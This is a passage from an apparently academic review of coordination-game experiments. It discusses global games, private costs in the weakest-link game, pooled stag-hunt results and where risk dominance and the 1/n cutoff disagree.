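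With tiny errors, the predicted switching point is 300. The subjects' estimated switching points ran from 289 to 511 under private information and from 344 to 504 under public information. The most common rule, which 19% of subjects reported, was the payoff-dominant rule of taking the risk whenever the safe payment was below 500. Private noise made people's switching points more varied but did not bring them down to 300.

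These results are hard to reconcile with global games as a description of how people reason. They are weaker evidence against using the theory to predict which way behaviour will move when payoffs change, which is how Heinemann and colleagues found it most useful.

### Private costs in the weakest-link game

Private information about one's own costs, unlike private information about a common payoff, leaves every equilibrium in place if the costs are independent. Li (2023) tested private information about costs in the weakest-link game itself, in *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia.

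In the part of the experiment that Li analysed, each of the eighty students played ten rounds with the same partner, choosing an effort of 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60. They earned one token for each unit of the lower of the two efforts and paid either 0.15 or 0.65 tokens for each unit of their own. In some sessions they knew their partner's cost, and in others they knew only that each of the two costs was equally likely. Both costs are below 1, so any effort is an equilibrium if both partners choose it, whether or not they know each other's costs.

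Li used the potential to predict where pairs would end up. The potential is highest at an effort of 40 if the two costs add up to more than 1, as when both are 0.65, and at 60 if they add up to less. Li expected subjects who did not know their partner's cost to start with lower efforts, because they faced more uncertainty, and then to learn from the partner's choices. Li therefore expected that knowing the partner's cost would make little difference by the end.

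In the first round, students with a cost of 0.65 whose partner had the same cost chose lower efforts when they did not know their partner's cost (p < 0.01). Knowing it made no detectable difference for the other three combinations of own cost and partner's cost, and by the tenth round it made no detectable difference for any combination.

This partly supports the prediction, but not the reason given for it. Li found no sign that students who reported being more averse to risk chose lower efforts. Another possible reason is that students who knew that both costs were high had heard of only one cost, whereas those in the uncertain sessions had heard of two and may have thought that someone with the "high" cost was supposed to do less.

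Averaging the potential over the possible costs, before the players learn anything about each other, gives a different prediction for the uncertain sessions. The average cost is 0.40, so each unit of common effort adds 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20 to the average potential, which is highest when everybody chooses 60 whatever their cost. By this calculation, not knowing the partner's cost should have raised effort among pairs with two high costs, but it lowered their effort in the first round.

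The test is also small. Only one session began with each of the three known combinations of costs, so any peculiarity of a session could be mistaken for an effect of information. About 40 students began without knowing their partner's cost, and only about ten of them would be expected to be in pairs where both partners had high costs. With so few people, finding no difference in the tenth round is weak evidence that there was none. Partners had also influenced each other by then, so their choices were no longer independent observations.

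Li did find that learning about a partner mattered. Among low-cost students who did not know their partner's cost, those with a low-cost partner chose higher efforts by the tenth round than those with a high-cost partner. Students could learn about their partner's cost only because the pairs stayed together. In a weakest-link game among strangers, private costs might have a longer-lasting effect.

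### Evidence from many stag hunts

Each experiment tests only a few payoffs, so no single one shows clearly whether subjects follow risk dominance. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments, which together had 970 subjects and 18 combinations of payoffs. All eight experiments used two players and two choices, without communication or fixed partners.

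Dal Bó and colleagues measured the robustness of the risky choice as the highest probability of the partner choosing safe at which the risky choice is still worthwhile. In the two-effort weakest-link game, this probability is one minus the cost ratio, or 75% when a = 4 and b = 1. The risky choice is risk-dominant when the probability is above 50%.

In the pooled data, more subjects took the risk when this number was higher, and the relationship grew stronger with experience. Risk dominance did not reliably predict whether most subjects would take the risk. By the eighth round, most did in the two treatments where the risky choice was risk-dominant. In the treatments where it was not, or where the two choices tied, the share who took the risk ranged from 0% to 90%, and it reached 100% in some sessions. Subjects who were likely to meet the same partner several times took the risk more often,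 which may account for part of this range.

The earlier experiments covered few kinds of games. In 13 of the 18 treatments, the number was between 20% and 33%. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts at once in each of fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. Two people who both took the risk earned 90 each, and two who both played safe earned 60 each. The payoffs for a mismatch varied between games. A selection of the results:

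| Highest probability of a safe partner at which the risk is worthwhile | Took the risk in round 1 | Took the risk in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 33% | 44% | 10% |
| 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 77% | 84% | 97% |

The shares generally rise with the number in the first column, but there is no jump at 50%. Only 40% of subjects ended up making the risky choice at 53%, where it is risk-dominant, compared with half at 20%, where it is not. Results also differed between groups playing the same game. At 57%, one session ended with more than 90% of subjects taking the risk and another with less than 20%. Both outcomes are equilibria, so we would expect such differences if early choices decide which one a group reaches.

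Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain these patterns. Another 70 students earned chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk. By round fifteen, their choices did not differ significantly from the first group's in any of the sixteen games.

Whether subjects were playing other games at the same time mattered much more. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students only one of the sixteen games, many more took the risk. In the 38% game, the share taking it rose with experience to a high level, compared with a final 20% among students who played all sixteen games at once. Having more choices within one game did not reproduce the lower rates. A theory that uses only a game's own payoffs cannot explain why the rates differed, because the payoffs were the same.

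### Costs at which the theories disagree

Carlsson and Ganslandt had asked for an experiment at costs where risk dominance and the 1/n cutoff make opposite predictions. Two-player stag hunts cannot provide one, because both rules have a cutoff of 1/2. For three players, the 1/n cutoff is 0.33 and the risk-dominance cutoff is 0.38, so the cost ratio must fall between them. Goeree and Holt used groups of three, but their cost ratios were 0.1 and 0.5, and both rules predict high effort at the first and low effort at the second.

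In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment with groups of fifteen, risk dominance predicts a switching point of 67.4 in the harder version with a fixed payment of 50, and vanishing noise predicts 64. The observed average was about 53 when everybody saw Y, far below both. In the harder version with a payment of 20, the two rules make the same prediction. The results therefore contradict both predictions for the higher payment, but they don't show which rule describes people better.

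The running example with five players would be a direct test, because its cost ratio of 0.25 lies between the two cutoffs. But any real group's choices will be noisy. With the noise Goeree and Holt estimated for pairs, the logit average at this cost ratio would be about 135 on their scale from 110 to 170. Their subjects began near 140, so a group could stay close to its starting point and still be consistent with the logit equilibrium. The experiment would need many sessions to show whether the average was drifting down, and groups might settle at different levels depending on how they began.

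Another way to separate theories is to give players different payoffs. The global-game solution is the best reply to Laplacian beliefs when all players have the same payoffs and two choices, but the two can disagree when payoffs differ across players. In that case, Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that Laplacian beliefs predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution did.

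They can disagree in the weakest-link game. When a = 4 and three players have costs of 0.5, 1 and 2.6, vanishing noise selects low effort, by Basteck and colleagues' rule. But if each player sees a 1/3 chance that both others will choose high, each would choose high only at a cost below 1.33, so the first two would make the effort and the third would not. The first two would lose 0.5 and 1, because the group's lowest effort would still be zero. If people reason in this simpler way when their costs differ, their first choices need not form an equilibrium.
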